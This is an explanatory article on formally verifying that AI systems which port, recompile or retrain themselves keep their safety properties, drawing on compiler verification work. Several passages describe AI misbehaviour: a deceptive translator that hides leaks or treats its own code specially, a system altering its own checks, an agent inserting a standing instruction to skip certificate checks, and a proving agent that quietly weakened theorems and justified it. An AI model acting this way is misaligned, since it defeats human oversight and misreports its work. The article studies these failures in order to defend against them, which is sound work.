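# Verifying that an AI which rebuilds or ports itself keeps its safety properties

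## What it means for an AI to rebuild itself and stay safe

Current AI systems consist of a model and the ordinary software around it. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The software passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and runs the model's arithmetic on a particular type of chip. AI systems now do much of the work of replacing both parts. They rewrite the software in other programming languages, write the low-level code needed to run a model on new chips, and help to train the next model. Anyone who relies on the new version needs some reason to believe that the limits on the old one still hold.

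Computer scientists encountered this problem in compilers long before language models existed. A compiler translates code that people write into instructions that a processor executes, and a bug in the compiler can break a correct program. Most of the vocabulary for the AI case comes from compiler research. The translator is whatever turns the old version into the new one, whether that is a compiler, a language model or a training pipeline. The source is the old version, and the target is the new one.

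### Three kinds of rebuild

An AI system can replace the software around a model without changing the model. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes the rebuilding of the interface through which customers, and Anthropic's own applications, reach the company's model Claude. The old version was in Python, and Claude wrote a first version of the core request path in Rust, a language that needs far less processor time, in about a week. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also runs on rebuilt software. Its JavaScript is executed by a program called Bun, which has a Rust port. A port is a reimplementation in another language, on other hardware or in another number format that should behave the same as the original. Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which is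 good evidence that it had moved to the Rust port.

Here the source and target are both programs, and "the same" can mean anything from the new program passing the old one's tests to it giving exactly the response the old one would have given to every request. Passing the tests was not enough for Anthropic, because users of a live system come to rely on edge cases and quirks that no test covers, and it is hard to write a definition of "correct" that includes them all.

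A model can also keep its weights and move to other chips. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that Claude Mythos Preview took about three days to get prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads its input, running for one model on AMD's MI355X chips. Such work could otherwise take up to twelve months. The source is the weights with the old arithmetic code, and the target is the same weights with new code, sometimes in a shorter number format that stores each weight less precisely. Bit-for-bit agreement is rarely realistic, because computers round after every operation and different chips add up long sums in different orders. So "the same" has to mean something looser, such as the same most likely next word or the same scores on a set of tests, and somebody has to decide how much drift is acceptable.

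The most drastic rebuild produces a successor, a newly trained model that replaces an older one. The translator is the whole training pipeline, including any data, code and grading the old model contributed. The new network's weights don't correspond to the old one's, so the two can't be compared weight by weight. The successor is also meant to do things the old model could not, so its behaviour should not be identical. Only selected properties can be expected to stay the same, for example that the successor declines the requests its predecessor declined.

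Real systems mix these cases. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that make lasting changes to their own models, prompts, memories, tools and workflows. Stored prompts and memories are hard to classify. An engineer can read and delete them like other parts of the software, but they work by steering the model, and their effects are hard to predict from the text alone.

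### Rules in code and tendencies in weights

Code enforces some of a system's safety properties. A permission check stops an agent from deleting files without approval, a log records each command, and a filter blocks an answer that contains a password. Other properties exist only as tendencies that training put into the weights, such as refusing to help with a weapon or reporting honestly that a test failed.

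Properties in code can be proved, and proving them now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. No comparable proof is available for refusal or honesty, if only because nobody has exactly defined a harmful request or an honest answer. The evidence for learned properties comes from samples of behaviour, and these properties can change unintentionally. Pu and colleagues cite findings that even benign fine-tuning, meaning further training on harmless material, can weaken a model's safety.

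Rewriting the surrounding software therefore directly endangers the permission check and the log. It leaves the weights unchanged but can still change how the model behaves, for example by dropping a line of standing instructions from the model's input. Moving to new hardware leaves the agent's permission rules unchanged but slightly alters every calculation behind the model's answers. Replacing the model with a successor puts all the learned properties in doubt. The permission checks remain in place, but a filter for known dangerous commands may miss new ones that a more capable model comes up with.

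### Traces and refinement

Proving that a rebuild preserved a property requires an exact definition of behaviour. The usual starting point is the trace, a record of a program's interactions with the outside world in one run: the messages it sends, the files it writes and the replies it receives, in order. The behaviour of a program, written Beh(program), is the set of all its possible traces. A program can have many traces because its inputs vary and because it may leave some matters open, such as which of two parallel tasks finishes first. A specification defines exactly which behaviour is acceptable. In the simplest case, it is also a set of traces.

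Kim, Ryu and Hong (2026), in *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof*, use the standard criterion for a correct translation, which is refinement. The target refines the source if every behaviour of the target is also a behaviour of the source:

Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source)

Equivalence is stricter because it requires the two sets to be equal. Researchers often settle for refinement because programmers leave some choices open in the source on purpose. If a program may handle two tasks in either order, the translator should be free to pick the faster one. When the source leaves no choices open and the target responds to every input, refinement and equivalence are the same.

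The comparison only makes sense if both sets describe events in the same terms. The existing formal definitions of C and Rust did not allow this, because they modelled values and memory differently. Kim and colleagues therefore compiled both programs to a common intermediate language and compared them there. Comparing two versions of an agent raises the same problem. If the new version writes one log line where the old one wrote two, its trace is, strictly speaking, different, and a person has to decide whether the difference matters.

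Refinement preserves every rule of the form "no run ever does X". Let P be the set of all traces in which X does not happen. The source obeys the rule if all its traces lie in P. If the target refines the source, then

Beh(target) ⊆ Beh(source) ⊆ P

and the target obeys the rule as well. The argument does not depend on what X is or on how the translator works. It also extends to any number of rebuilds: if each version refines the one before, the tenth inherits the rule from the first.

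*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives two examples of rules that apply unchanged to agents: a system may not write to the network after reading from a file, and every operation must be allowed by the requester's rights. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property, in a narrower sense than the one common in AI. A run violates a safety property when a specific bad thing happens at a finite point, and nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Refinement preserves these rules, and also rules that require a good thing to happen, such as every request eventually getting an answer, because whether a run satisfies either kind of rule depends on that run alone.

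The definition also suits agents because, when a program interacts with its environment, the set that Kim and colleagues define contains a trace for every response the environment could give. An engineer can treat the model as part of the environment of the software around it, since the software sends the model text and receives a reply. The main attraction of putting a rule into code is that a proof of the rule, such as one showing that no deletion happens without a recorded approval, then holds whatever the model replies, even after someone installs a successor.

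The same definition rules out almost nothing when applied to the model itself. A language model usually picks each word at random, and every word has some chance of being picked unless the software excludes the unlikely ones. Without that cutoff, the source model can produce nearly any text, including harmful text, so almost any other model refines it. The important property is how often the model refuses, which depends on all its runs together. Clarkson and Schneider discuss a similar case, a service contract that limits the mean response time over all runs. A slow run may be acceptable if such runs are rare, so nobody can judge it without looking at the others.

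### Why refinement can break secrecy

Secrecy also depends on comparing runs. A secret is safe from an observer if, for every run, another run looks the same to the observer but has a different secret. Refinement allows a translator to remove runs, and if it removes that other run, the observer can work out the secret.

Suppose a company's agent keeps one log for all employees. An employee asks for her own entries, A and B. The specification requires the agent to return exactly those two entries, in any order. The log may also contain an entry she is not allowed to see, recording that the security team is investigating her. The old agent returns A and B in random order. The port returns them in the order they are stored on disk, because that is faster, and the hidden entry, if there is one, happens to push A behind B.

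| Investigation under way? | Order the employee sees | Possible with the old agent | Possible with the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | A, B | Yes | Yes |
| No | B, A | Yes | No |
| Yes | A, B | Yes | No |
| Yes | B, A | Yes | Yes |

Both of the port's runs are among the old agent's four, so the port refines the old agent. Both also obey the rule that the employee receives only her own entries. She could infer nothing from the order with the old agent, but with the port, an employee who has noticed the pattern and sees B first can conclude that she is under investigation. This can happen by accident, but a hostile translator could also arrange it deliberately, and its output would pass the same check.

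The example adapts one from *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, an essay that proposes self-compiling compilers as a test case for AI alignment. In the essay, a mail server's specification lets it list messages in any order and doesn't prevent it from basing that order on another user's inbox. A compiler that serves many customers has the same weakness, since it could choose among equally correct outputs in a way that discloses one customer's code to another.

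This problem has been known for decades. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) credits a 1989 paper by Jacob as one of the first to show that a correct refinement need not preserve the security of information flow. Ordinary compilers have the same problem. *Witnessing Secure Compilation* (Namjoshi and Tabajara, 2019) points out that standard optimisations can weaken or break a program's security properties even though they preserve its input-output behaviour. In a well-known example, a program overwrites a password in memory after using it. Because no later step reads that memory, an optimiser may delete the overwrite as unnecessary. The program's output stays the same, but the password remains in memory, where an attacker can find it.

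Clarkson and Schneider worked out which properties survive refinement. They treat a system as a set of traces and a security policy as the set of systems it permits, which they call a hyperproperty. Refinement preserves hyperproperties that are subset-closed, meaning that if a system satisfies the policy, so does any system with only some of its traces. The old agent's kind of secrecy is not subset-closed, as the table shows. Observational determinism, a stricter policy that is subset-closed, requires two runs that look alike to the observer at the start to look alike throughout. An agent that returns entries in random order violates this policy, but one that always sorts them by date satisfies it, as does every refinement of that agent.

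One remedy, then, is to remove the freedom from the specification before the port begins. This is harder if the translator needs that freedom to optimise. For that case, *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers* suggests listing acceptable behaviours, each deterministic and dependent only on information that need not be secret, and having the system pick exactly one, though writing the list is the hard part.

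Alur, Černý and Zdancewic, in *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, change the definition of refinement instead. For every run of the target, they require a run of the source that looks the same to the observer and lets the observer deduce at least as much. The ported log agent fails this test, while a port that always returns A before B passes. Their definition is looser than a fixed confidentiality rule because it lets the target leak secrets that the source already leaks.

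Plain equivalence would also have caught the bad port, since two of the four runs are missing, but for the same reason it would have rejected the harmless port that always returns A first. None of these definitions covers anything that the traces leave out. If traces do not record time, a port can return the right entries in the right order, take a little longer whenever the hidden entry exists, and still count as equivalent. An employee who times the responses then learns the same thing she would have learned from the order.

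### A faithful port keeps the faults

Refinement relates the target to the source, so it guarantees no more safety than the source has. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent revises both another agent and its own procedure for making revisions. The experimenters planted tasks that used self-signed certificates, which are proofs of a website's identity that no outside authority has confirmed. The revising agent then added a standing instruction to skip the certificate check. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, even after further rounds of improvement on clean tasks. The fault passed intact between those later versions, as a faithful rebuild requires.

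Formal refinement has an extreme version of this. Some errors in C, such as division by zero, have "undefined behaviour", meaning the language places no restriction on what happens next. Under Kim and colleagues' definition, a program that reaches such an error has every possible trace from that point on. Anything the target does after that point therefore counts as a refinement, so a valid proof of correct translation gives no protection once the source has reached the error.

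A safer version can also fail the test. If engineers add a permission check during a port, the new version refuses a request that the old one carried out, and that refusal is not among the old version's traces. The engineers then have to either amend the specification before comparing the versions or check the rule directly on the new version. The direct check is usually better for a short list of hard rules, since they can prove that the new version never deletes files without approval without referring to the old one. Comparing the two versions is most useful for behaviour that nobody wrote down, such as the quirks that users of the Messages API depend on.

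### Who checks, and with what

Every guarantee depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has checked as part of it. Kim and colleagues shrink this base considerably. AI agents write the proofs, but nobody has to trust the agents because a proof checker examines the result. The checker is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules of a fixed logic. The trusted base still includes the checker, the formal definition of the intermediate language, the compilers that translate C and Rust into that language, and the compilers that turn it into machine code.

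The specification is also included and may be the weakest part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model of the code and its own specification, and that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the model and the specification becomes the bottleneck. In the log example, a proof checker would correctly accept a proof that the leaking port refines the old agent.

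When people compile somebody else's program, most of the components they have to trust are separate from the program being translated. A system that rebuilds itself can remove that separation. It may write both the new version and its tests, and carry the same misunderstanding into both. It may administer the machine on which the old and new versions run side by side. The checks can even be part of the software it is replacing, so Pu and colleagues call for reassessing existing protections once a system can modify its own validation, access control or auditing. A translator built to deceive could also recognise its own code and treat it differently from all other code.

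The system being translated could have influenced both the checker and the tools used to check whether the target refines the source. A useful checker therefore has to be out of that system's reach and small enough for people to examine. Verified compilers are the most developed attempt to meet these requirements. They come with a machine-checked proof that their output refines their input for every program they accept, and at least one, CakeML, has compiled itself.

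## Proving the translator correct

A proof that a translator is correct has to cover every program that anyone might give it. The best-known compiler with such a proof is CompCert, which translates C, a language common in aircraft and other embedded systems, into processor instructions. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes a version for PowerPC processors. He and his colleagues wrote most of the compiler, and all of its proof, in Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq. People build a proof in Coq interactively, and a small proof checker inside it then checks every step.

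### How CompCert's proof works

The proof starts from a semantics for each language, a mathematical definition of how programs in that language run. A semantics defines the state of a running program, including its position in the code and the contents of memory, and how each instruction changes that state. CompCert needs a semantics for a large subset of C, for PowerPC code and for each of the eight languages in between.

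The observable behaviour of a program is its trace together with the way the run ends. The program may finish, run forever or "go wrong", for example by reading outside an array. Leroy's theorem holds for every source S, every target T and every behaviour B that does not go wrong:

If Comp(S) = OK(T) and S ⇓ B, then T ⇓ B

Comp is the compiler, OK(T) means that it succeeded and produced T, and S ⇓ B means that S runs with behaviour B. The formula means that if the compiler produces a target and the source runs without error, the target produces the same trace as the source and ends the same way.

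Refinement goes in the other direction, requiring every behaviour of the target to be a behaviour of the source. The two agree here because the languages are deterministic. Given the same responses from the outside world, the target has only one behaviour, so if it shares behaviour B with the source, it has no behaviour that the source lacks. Leroy preferred to prove the source-to-target direction because the proof can then follow the source program's run one step at a time.

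The theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, so a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it. Leroy leaves that problem to ordinary testing.

CompCert translates in 14 passes, and each pass has its own proof. The usual method is a simulation argument. For each pass, the researchers define a relation, written ~, that matches states of the program before the pass with states of the program after it. They show that the starting states match, and then prove one fact about every possible step:

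If s₁ ~ t₁, and s₁ moves to s₂ while producing events e, then t₁ can move to some t₂ while producing the same events e, and s₂ ~ t₂

The two programs start in matching states and every step keeps them matched, so they produce the same trace however long they run.

The hard part is choosing the relation. One pass assigns any number of program variables to the processor's few registers. Any good assignment lets two variables share a register if the program has finished with one before it needs the other, so the relation can't require every variable to have the same value as its register. Leroy requires equal values only for variables that the program may still read. The rest of the proof was then a routine check of each type of instruction.

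Combining the correctness proofs for the passes is easy by comparison. If the first pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the second turns I into T, then S ⇓ B implies I ⇓ B, which implies T ⇓ B. The same argument covers 14 passes, as long as the target language of each pass has exactly the semantics that the next pass assumes for its source language.

This took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. The proof accounted for 76% of the lines and the compiler's algorithms for 14%. On a small set of test programs, the compiled code ran 12% slower on average than the output of GCC, a standard C compiler, at its second optimisation level.

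### What the theorem leaves out

Leroy lists what users of CompCert still have to trust:

- the semantics of C and of PowerPC code;
- the unproved parts of the compiler, which are the parser that reads the program text and the assembler and linker that produce the final executable file;
- the tools that turned CompCert itself into an executable, namely Coq's code extractor and the compiler and runtime for Caml, another programming language;
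- Coq itself.

He worries least about Coq and most about the semantics, because no proof can establish that a formal definition of C matches the C standard and what working programmers mean by C. Random tests with a tool called Csmith later found bugs in these outer parts.

The Caml tools matter most for a system that rebuilds itself. Leroy's theorem is about an algorithm written in Coq, but people run the program that the Caml compiler produces from that algorithm. A bug in the compiler could invalidate the guarantee even if the proof is correct.

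It would help if CompCert could compile itself, but it accepts programs in C and its developers wrote it in Coq's language. Adam Chlipala, who wrote *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, has the same problem with his Fiat Cryptography, whose compiler accepts too little of Coq's language to compile itself. CompCert does have an indirect route, because a compiler called CertiCoq translates Coq's language into C, which CompCert can then compile. But *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) reports that researchers had verified only CertiCoq's components and were still working on a single theorem for the whole path.

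### A verified compiler that compiled itself

CakeML is a programming language close to Standard ML. In 2014, *CakeML*, by Kumar, Myreen and colleagues, reported that the language's verified compiler had compiled itself, which they believed to be a first for any verified compiler. They defined the compiler as a mathematical function in HOL4, another proof assistant.

Kumar (2016), in *Self-compilation and self-verification*, explains how three theorems fit together:

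| Theorem | What it establishes |
|---|---|
| Correctness | For every input program, the compiler function's output implements that program |
| Certificate | A particular CakeML program, K, implements the compiler function |
| Bootstrapping | Given K as input, the compiler function outputs a particular piece of low-level code, M |

M implements K, and K implements the compiler function, so M is a working compiler with a proof.

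HOL4 produced M by evaluating the compiler function inside the logic. It replaced terms with equal terms, proving each step, until only a list of instructions remained. The calculation used no existing compiler, which removes the weak point in CompCert's third item and means that no earlier executable could pass on a self-copying backdoor like the one Ken Thompson described in 1984. The team still had to trust HOL4, the operating system, the processor model and a short C program that loads the code into memory.

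The guarantee has an exception for memory. As Kumar and colleagues state it, the compiled system finishes with permitted output, runs forever where the source program would, or stops with an out-of-memory error. CakeML's semantics assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025), about a newer compiler that reuses the lower half of CakeML's, similarly requires that the code have enough stack space. An agent that stops early can still obey "never delete a file without approval", provided it ran correctly until then, but it cannot obey "answer every request".

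CakeML is still in active use. Its compiler now produces code for six types of processor, and the project offers the self-compiled version for download.

### Correctness through any number of generations

A compiler is a program, so a theorem about every program it compiles also applies when it compiles itself. Chlipala uses this to argue that a compiler can stay correct however many times it recompiles itself.

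A compiler is correct if every target it produces refines the source it was given. Let K be the compiler's own source code and E₀ its first executable. Each executable Eₙ compiles K to produce the next one, Eₙ₊₁. The argument requires that E₀ is correct and that K is correct, meaning that every run K allows is a correct translation.

Now suppose that Eₙ is correct. It produced Eₙ₊₁ from K, so

Beh(Eₙ₊₁) ⊆ Beh(K)

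Every behaviour of K is a correct translation, and Eₙ₊₁ has no other behaviours, so Eₙ₊₁ is correct too. By induction, every later executable is also correct, so nobody has to inspect them individually.

The step assumes that the compiler accepts K and finishes compiling it. It also assumes that the real machine matches its formal model and has enough memory in every generation, that the file one generation writes is the file that runs next, and that the semantics stay the same throughout. Running a later generation on a new chip would require a semantics for that chip and a proof about the code generator that targets it.

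The most restrictive assumption is that K stays the same. If the compiler is deterministic, E₁ and E₂ both come from applying the same function to the same text, so they are identical. Self-compilation can make the compiler faster once, but after that it reproduces the same file. But an AI system that improves itself usually edits its source. The induction still works for a new source K′, but only after somebody writes a new proof that K′ is correct.

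### Milawa: replacing the checker itself

The theorem prover Milawa can replace its own proof checker. In *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound*, Davis and Myreen (2015) explain how it does so without starting to accept false statements.

Milawa begins with a checker that accepts only proofs written out in the smallest possible steps. Such proofs are easy to check but enormous. A user can write a more powerful checker that accepts larger steps and ask Milawa to adopt it with a command called "switch". Before Milawa agrees, its current checker must accept a proof of what Davis and Myreen call the fidelity claim, which is roughly:

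If New accepts x, then there is a proof p that Original accepts, and p proves the same formula as x

The new checker may therefore save work, but it must not prove anything the original checker could not, even when the tenth checker is approving the eleventh. This stops small departures from adding up, as they could if each checker only had to be close to the one before. Davis's project page, *Milawa*, describes a chain in which people verify the simple checker A by reading it, A verifies B, B verifies C, and all of them accept only formulas that A accepts.

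Davis and Myreen used 11 levels because a proof that the most powerful checker is faithful was too long for the first checker to handle. The second level added 26 simple rules of logic, and the proof that it was faithful already took up 1.7 GB. Later levels added larger steps, up to whole proof-search procedures. For one test theorem, an attempt to build a first-level proof failed with more than 25 GB of memory allocated. The second-level proof took almost nine hours to check, and the eleventh-level proof took under three minutes.

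The chain cannot show that the original checker was right, so Davis and Myreen worked outside Milawa, in HOL4. They proved that Milawa's logic is sound, that its central program follows the logic, and that a Lisp runtime they built for it executes that program correctly in x86 machine code. Together these results mean that Milawa, on that runtime, never accepts a false formula, whatever sequence of checkers it adopts. HOL4's logic is stronger than Milawa's, which helps because Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about its own proofs.

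While doing this they found two minor bugs in the original program, neither of which seems to have allowed a false proof. The program had only 1,700 lines, its author had designed it to be obviously correct, and many careful people had read it. Careful readers could also miss bugs in a checker meant to protect a self-modifying AI, even if it is "small enough for people to read".

HOL4 itself still has to be trusted. A prover could verify itself, but *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch* (2019) points out that a bug in the prover might be what lets it prove that it has no bugs. HOL4 runs on ML, so CakeML might one day compile HOL4, which was used to verify CakeML. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that this had not yet been done. CakeML lacked features that HOL4 uses, and a smaller verified prover, Candle, could not handle much of the reasoning in CakeML's correctness proof.

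### Chlipala's challenge

CompCert and CakeML do fairly little searching and mostly apply fixed methods to each program. In 2026 Chlipala challenged researchers to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and uses large amounts of parallel computing to search for better code. He thinks this resembles how engineers now improve the software that AI systems run on, where they have to try many designs because nobody can derive the best one directly. He also considers it a good test case because compilers have an exact definition of correctness and carry little risk of a catastrophe.

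Search removes the limit that made E₁ and E₂ identical. A faster compiler can try more candidates in an hour, so it may find a better version of itself, which can try still more. The induction still holds, because it only requires each target to refine its source. But the compiler can now choose among many correct targets, and Chlipala's two warnings are about how it might choose.

He warns engineers to treat nondeterminism as if their worst enemy made every choice that the specification leaves open. Fixing the order of the entries was enough for the log agent, but a compiler's specification cannot prescribe one exact output for every program without ruling out new optimisations. Parallel search makes this worse. If the compiler keeps the first good candidate that any processor finds, its output depends on how busy the processors were, which other customers' work can affect.

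The other warning concerns side channels, indirect routes by which information escapes. A mail server that gives the right answer and always takes the same total time may still write to memory on a different schedule depending on what is in the boss's inbox, and a spy who rents space on the same machine may be able to detect the difference. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities, showed that attackers can exploit such leaks in practice. Researchers can add timing and memory access to the trace and prove that neither depends on secrets, provided they think of the channel in advance.

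Chlipala's remedy is the list mentioned earlier, a menu of acceptable functions from which the system chooses one. The difference from a loose specification lies in when the system makes its choice:

| Specification | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Loose | For every input x, the output may be any y in Allowed(x) |
| Menu | For one function f on the menu, the output for every input x is f(x) |

The loose specification lets the system choose again for each input, and the choice can depend on a secret. With the menu, the system must commit to one function for all inputs, and no function on the menu uses secrets. A menu for the log agent might offer sorting by date and sorting by title. The port could use whichever was faster, but not the order on disk, because that depends on the hidden entry.

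He and his colleagues have already used a version of this idea to prove that compilers do not introduce timing leaks, so it works for at least one realistic problem. A compiler that rebuilds itself must meet an extra condition, because it chooses the function again in every generation and may have processed its customers' private code by then. The choice could reveal something about that code even if the function itself ignores secrets, so the choice must also depend only on public information.

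The menu is much less convincing for broader goals. Chlipala imagines a menu of ways to design factories, all of which respect human rights. Nobody knows how to define such a menu exactly, and doing so would require solving much of the problem the menu is meant to address.

No published compiler yet meets the whole challenge. One reader replied with a case study of a smaller version of the challenge, in which AI took several days to generate a compiler. Chlipala considered that far too slow and expected machine learning to play a supporting role at best. He also suggested that developers choose one proof system at the start and require a proof in it for every later version, so that no version has to justify a new system. Milawa follows this rule by keeping the same logic when its checkers change.

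Solidus, a project that the investment firm Paradigm announced in 2026, is a closer counterpart to the search part of the challenge. Paradigm's *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research* invites people and AI agents to build a verified compiler for Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. Contributors need not trust one another, because Lean, a proof assistant, checks what they submit. However, the contributors do the search outside the compiler. Like CompCert, Solidus also cannot compile itself, because it accepts a different language (Solidity) from the one its developers are writing it in (Lean).

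### Why a language model cannot be verified this way

CompCert's proof goes through the compiler's algorithm case by case, but a language model that translates code has no such algorithm. Its arithmetic is exactly defined, but its ability to translate comes from billions of weights, and nobody knows how to use facts about those weights to prove a theorem about the meaning of the code it writes.

Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) emphasises a different contrast, namely that the same prompt can produce different code each time, and a model update can change the results even with randomness switched off. Updates are a problem because a proof about one set of weights would not carry over to the next. Randomness alone would not prevent a proof, since refinement allows a translator to choose freely among correct targets. The more basic problem is that language models sometimes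 make mistakes, so the theorem that every target is correct would be false.

A model can, however, write a translator that does have a proof. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (Rinard, 2026) describes how Claude Code produced the Axon compiler in 34 days. The agent wrote the compiler, its proofs and even the definitions of the source language and the processor. Rinard supervised but did not read the verified code or the proofs, because Lean checked them. Axon's theorem also guarantees that the compiler produces a target program for every well-formed source program, which Leroy left to testing. A compiler that rejected everything would therefore not satisfy the theorem.

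When a proof became difficult, the agent sometimes weakened the theorem's conclusion, added assumptions or left part of it unproved, and gave reasons why this was acceptable. Lean flags unfinished proofs, but it accepts a complete proof of a weaker theorem, so a person still has to read what the theorem states. This is far less work than reading the proof, but if the agent is building a translator for its own code, it is the most important step for people to do themselves.

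People also have to examine the definitions behind the theorem. Axon at one point stored values in a register that Apple's operating system reserves for itself. An ordinary test caught the error, but Rinard notes that a correctness proof could easily have missed it, because the formal model described the processor and had no rule about the operating system.

An AI system that has to port its own software could likewise write a verified translator between the two languages and run its code through it. The translator could then handle every later version without a new proof. But the system would first need a full semantics for both languages, and writing one for Python would take a lot of work. For a single port, proving that one particular translation is correct takes less work.

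## Proving each translation correct after it is made

In *Translation Validation* (1998), Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman proposed checking each translation after the compiler produces it. A second tool tries to prove that the new target refines its source. If the tool can't prove this, the team doesn't use the target.

Every change to a verified compiler, even a minor one, means redoing the proof, so its developers become reluctant to improve it. Validation checks only the source and the target, so developers can change the compiler as often as they like. This benefit is even greater with language models, because a proof about one piece of code stays valid whichever model wrote the code and however the next model differs.

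Pnueli and colleagues split their tool into an analyser and a proof checker. The analyser compares the two programs and produces either a proof or a counterexample, which is a scenario in which the programs behave differently. The checker then examines the proof. A mistake in the analyser leads at worst to a proof that the checker rejects, so the analyser can be large and sophisticated. The checker can be simple enough for a person to verify by reading it.

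### Matching two programs step by step

*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applied the idea to GCC, comparing the program before and after each pass. In one example, a loop stores g × i + 3 at position i of an array, for i = 0, 1, 2 and so on. Addition is faster than multiplication, so the optimised loop, which has its own counter k, keeps a running value r that starts at 3 and grows by g on every turn.

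The validator first matches points in the two programs, here the start of each loop's body. It then relates their states at those points:

i = k and g × i + 3 = r

Finally it shows that every step keeps the relation true. It holds at the start, when i and k are 0 and r is 3. During one turn both counters go up by one and r becomes r + g, so the validator has to show that

g × (i + 1) + 3 = r + g

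The left side equals (g × i + 3) + g, which is r + g by the relation. Both loops therefore write the same values to the same positions, and they stop together because their counters agree. The proof covers loops of any length. CompCert uses the same simulation argument, but here it is applied to only one pair of programs.

Necula's validator inferred the relation itself, using simple rules about what GCC's optimisations usually do. No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent, so the validator sometimes rejected a correct translation. These false alarms were rare for most optimisations but affected about 10% of functions for some. Validation also made compilation four times slower. But Necula estimated that building a validator takes about as much effort as writing one compiler pass, and his prototype handled programs as large as GCC and the Linux kernel.

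When a translation must pass a check before it is used, a false alarm is better than a missed error. A false alarm wastes time and may cause a good translation to be rejected, but it doesn't let a bad one through.

Alive2, a later project, applies the method to optimisations in LLVM, the compiler framework behind the main C and Rust compilers. It gives logical formulas to an automatic solver and checks each loop only up to a fixed number of iterations. seL4, a small operating system kernel, had a proof about its C code, but an ordinary compiler could have invalidated the result. *Translation validation for a verified OS kernel*, by Sewell, Myreen and Klein, closed that gap in 2013 by checking the compiled binary against the C code. *Language-Parametric Compiler Validation with Application to LLVM* (2021) cites seL4's need for a custom solution as an example of how unverified compilers limit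 the guarantees of everything built with them.

### Code that arrives with its own proof

Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the 1990s for computers that run programs from strangers. The receiving computer publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may read only its own memory. The supplier sends a program with a proof that it follows the policy. The receiver works out from the program what must be proved, and a small checker accepts or rejects the supplied proof. The receiver doesn't need to trust the supplier or know how the supplier found the proof. If someone alters the program on the way, the checker will reject the original proof unless it also shows that the altered program follows the policy.

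Checking a safety policy, like the direct check of a hard rule described earlier, involves only the target program. A program that does nothing would satisfy a rule against unapproved deletions, so the supplier has to prove something stronger, such as refinement, to show that a port still does its job.

Even a weak policy catches errors. Touchstone, a compiler for a restricted form of C, proves only that its output is type-safe, roughly that the program never treats one kind of data as another. Necula reports that this check exposed many bugs in Touchstone early on, some in code reused from mature compilers.

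Proof-carrying code suits AI systems because it lets an unreliable supplier write the proof, which is the hard part. Until recently, however, AI agents could rarely write such proofs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a 2025 attempt to use Claude Code to formalise, in Lean, a paper about concurrent programs. The agent completed about half the plan, but the researcher supervising it thought he would have been faster by hand. Its worst mistakes were conceptual and caused no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstandings into comments and later relied on them. More than 60% of the Lean code was definitions, which Lean cannot check against the paper.

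Agents soon became much better at finding proofs. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, gave models 423 specifications and asked for code with a Lean proof that it was correct. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95.0% of them, using at most 50 model calls for each.

### How R2C2 checks a translation from C to Rust

Necula's validator worked because he knew what kinds of changes GCC makes. A language model translating C into Rust may reorganise the code in any way, so no fixed set of rules will find the relation between the two programs every time. Kim and colleagues' tool, R2C2, uses AI agents to search for the proof instead.

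The running example is a function called has_duplicate, which reports whether any number occurs twice in a list. The C version copies the list, sorts the copy and compares each number with the one before it. Given 3, 1, 3, it sorts the copy into 1, 3, 3 and finds the match on its second comparison. The Rust version uses a library routine that slides a window two numbers wide along the sorted copy.

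R2C2 first compiles both versions to LLVM's intermediate language, where the sliding window becomes an ordinary loop. The C copy of the data is still a bare block of memory on the stack, while the Rust copy is a small record that contains a length, a capacity and the address of a block elsewhere. Because the bytes differ, R2C2 relates each copy to an abstract value, here a list of numbers. The proof then follows the two programs side by side. In the table, L is the input list and S is L in sorted order.

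| Stage | C version | Rust version | Relation after this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Receives an address and a length | Receives an address and a length | Both inputs represent L |
| Copy | Copies the numbers to the stack | Copies the numbers to a new record | Both copies represent L |
| Sort | Calls a C sorting function | Calls Rust's sorting function | Both copies represent S |
| Loop | Compares positions i − 1 and i | Compares the two numbers in the window | Both have compared the same pairs of numbers in S |
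| Return | Returns the answer | Frees the copy and returns the answer | Same answer, and both inputs still represent L |

For the sorting stage, the proof uses a specification of each sorting function rather than its code. The specification states that after the function runs, the same memory represents a sorted version of the same list. For the loop, the proof shows that if the two programs start an iteration in matching states, then either both stop with the same answer or both start the next iteration in matching states. This argument covers lists of any length that fits in the computer's memory.

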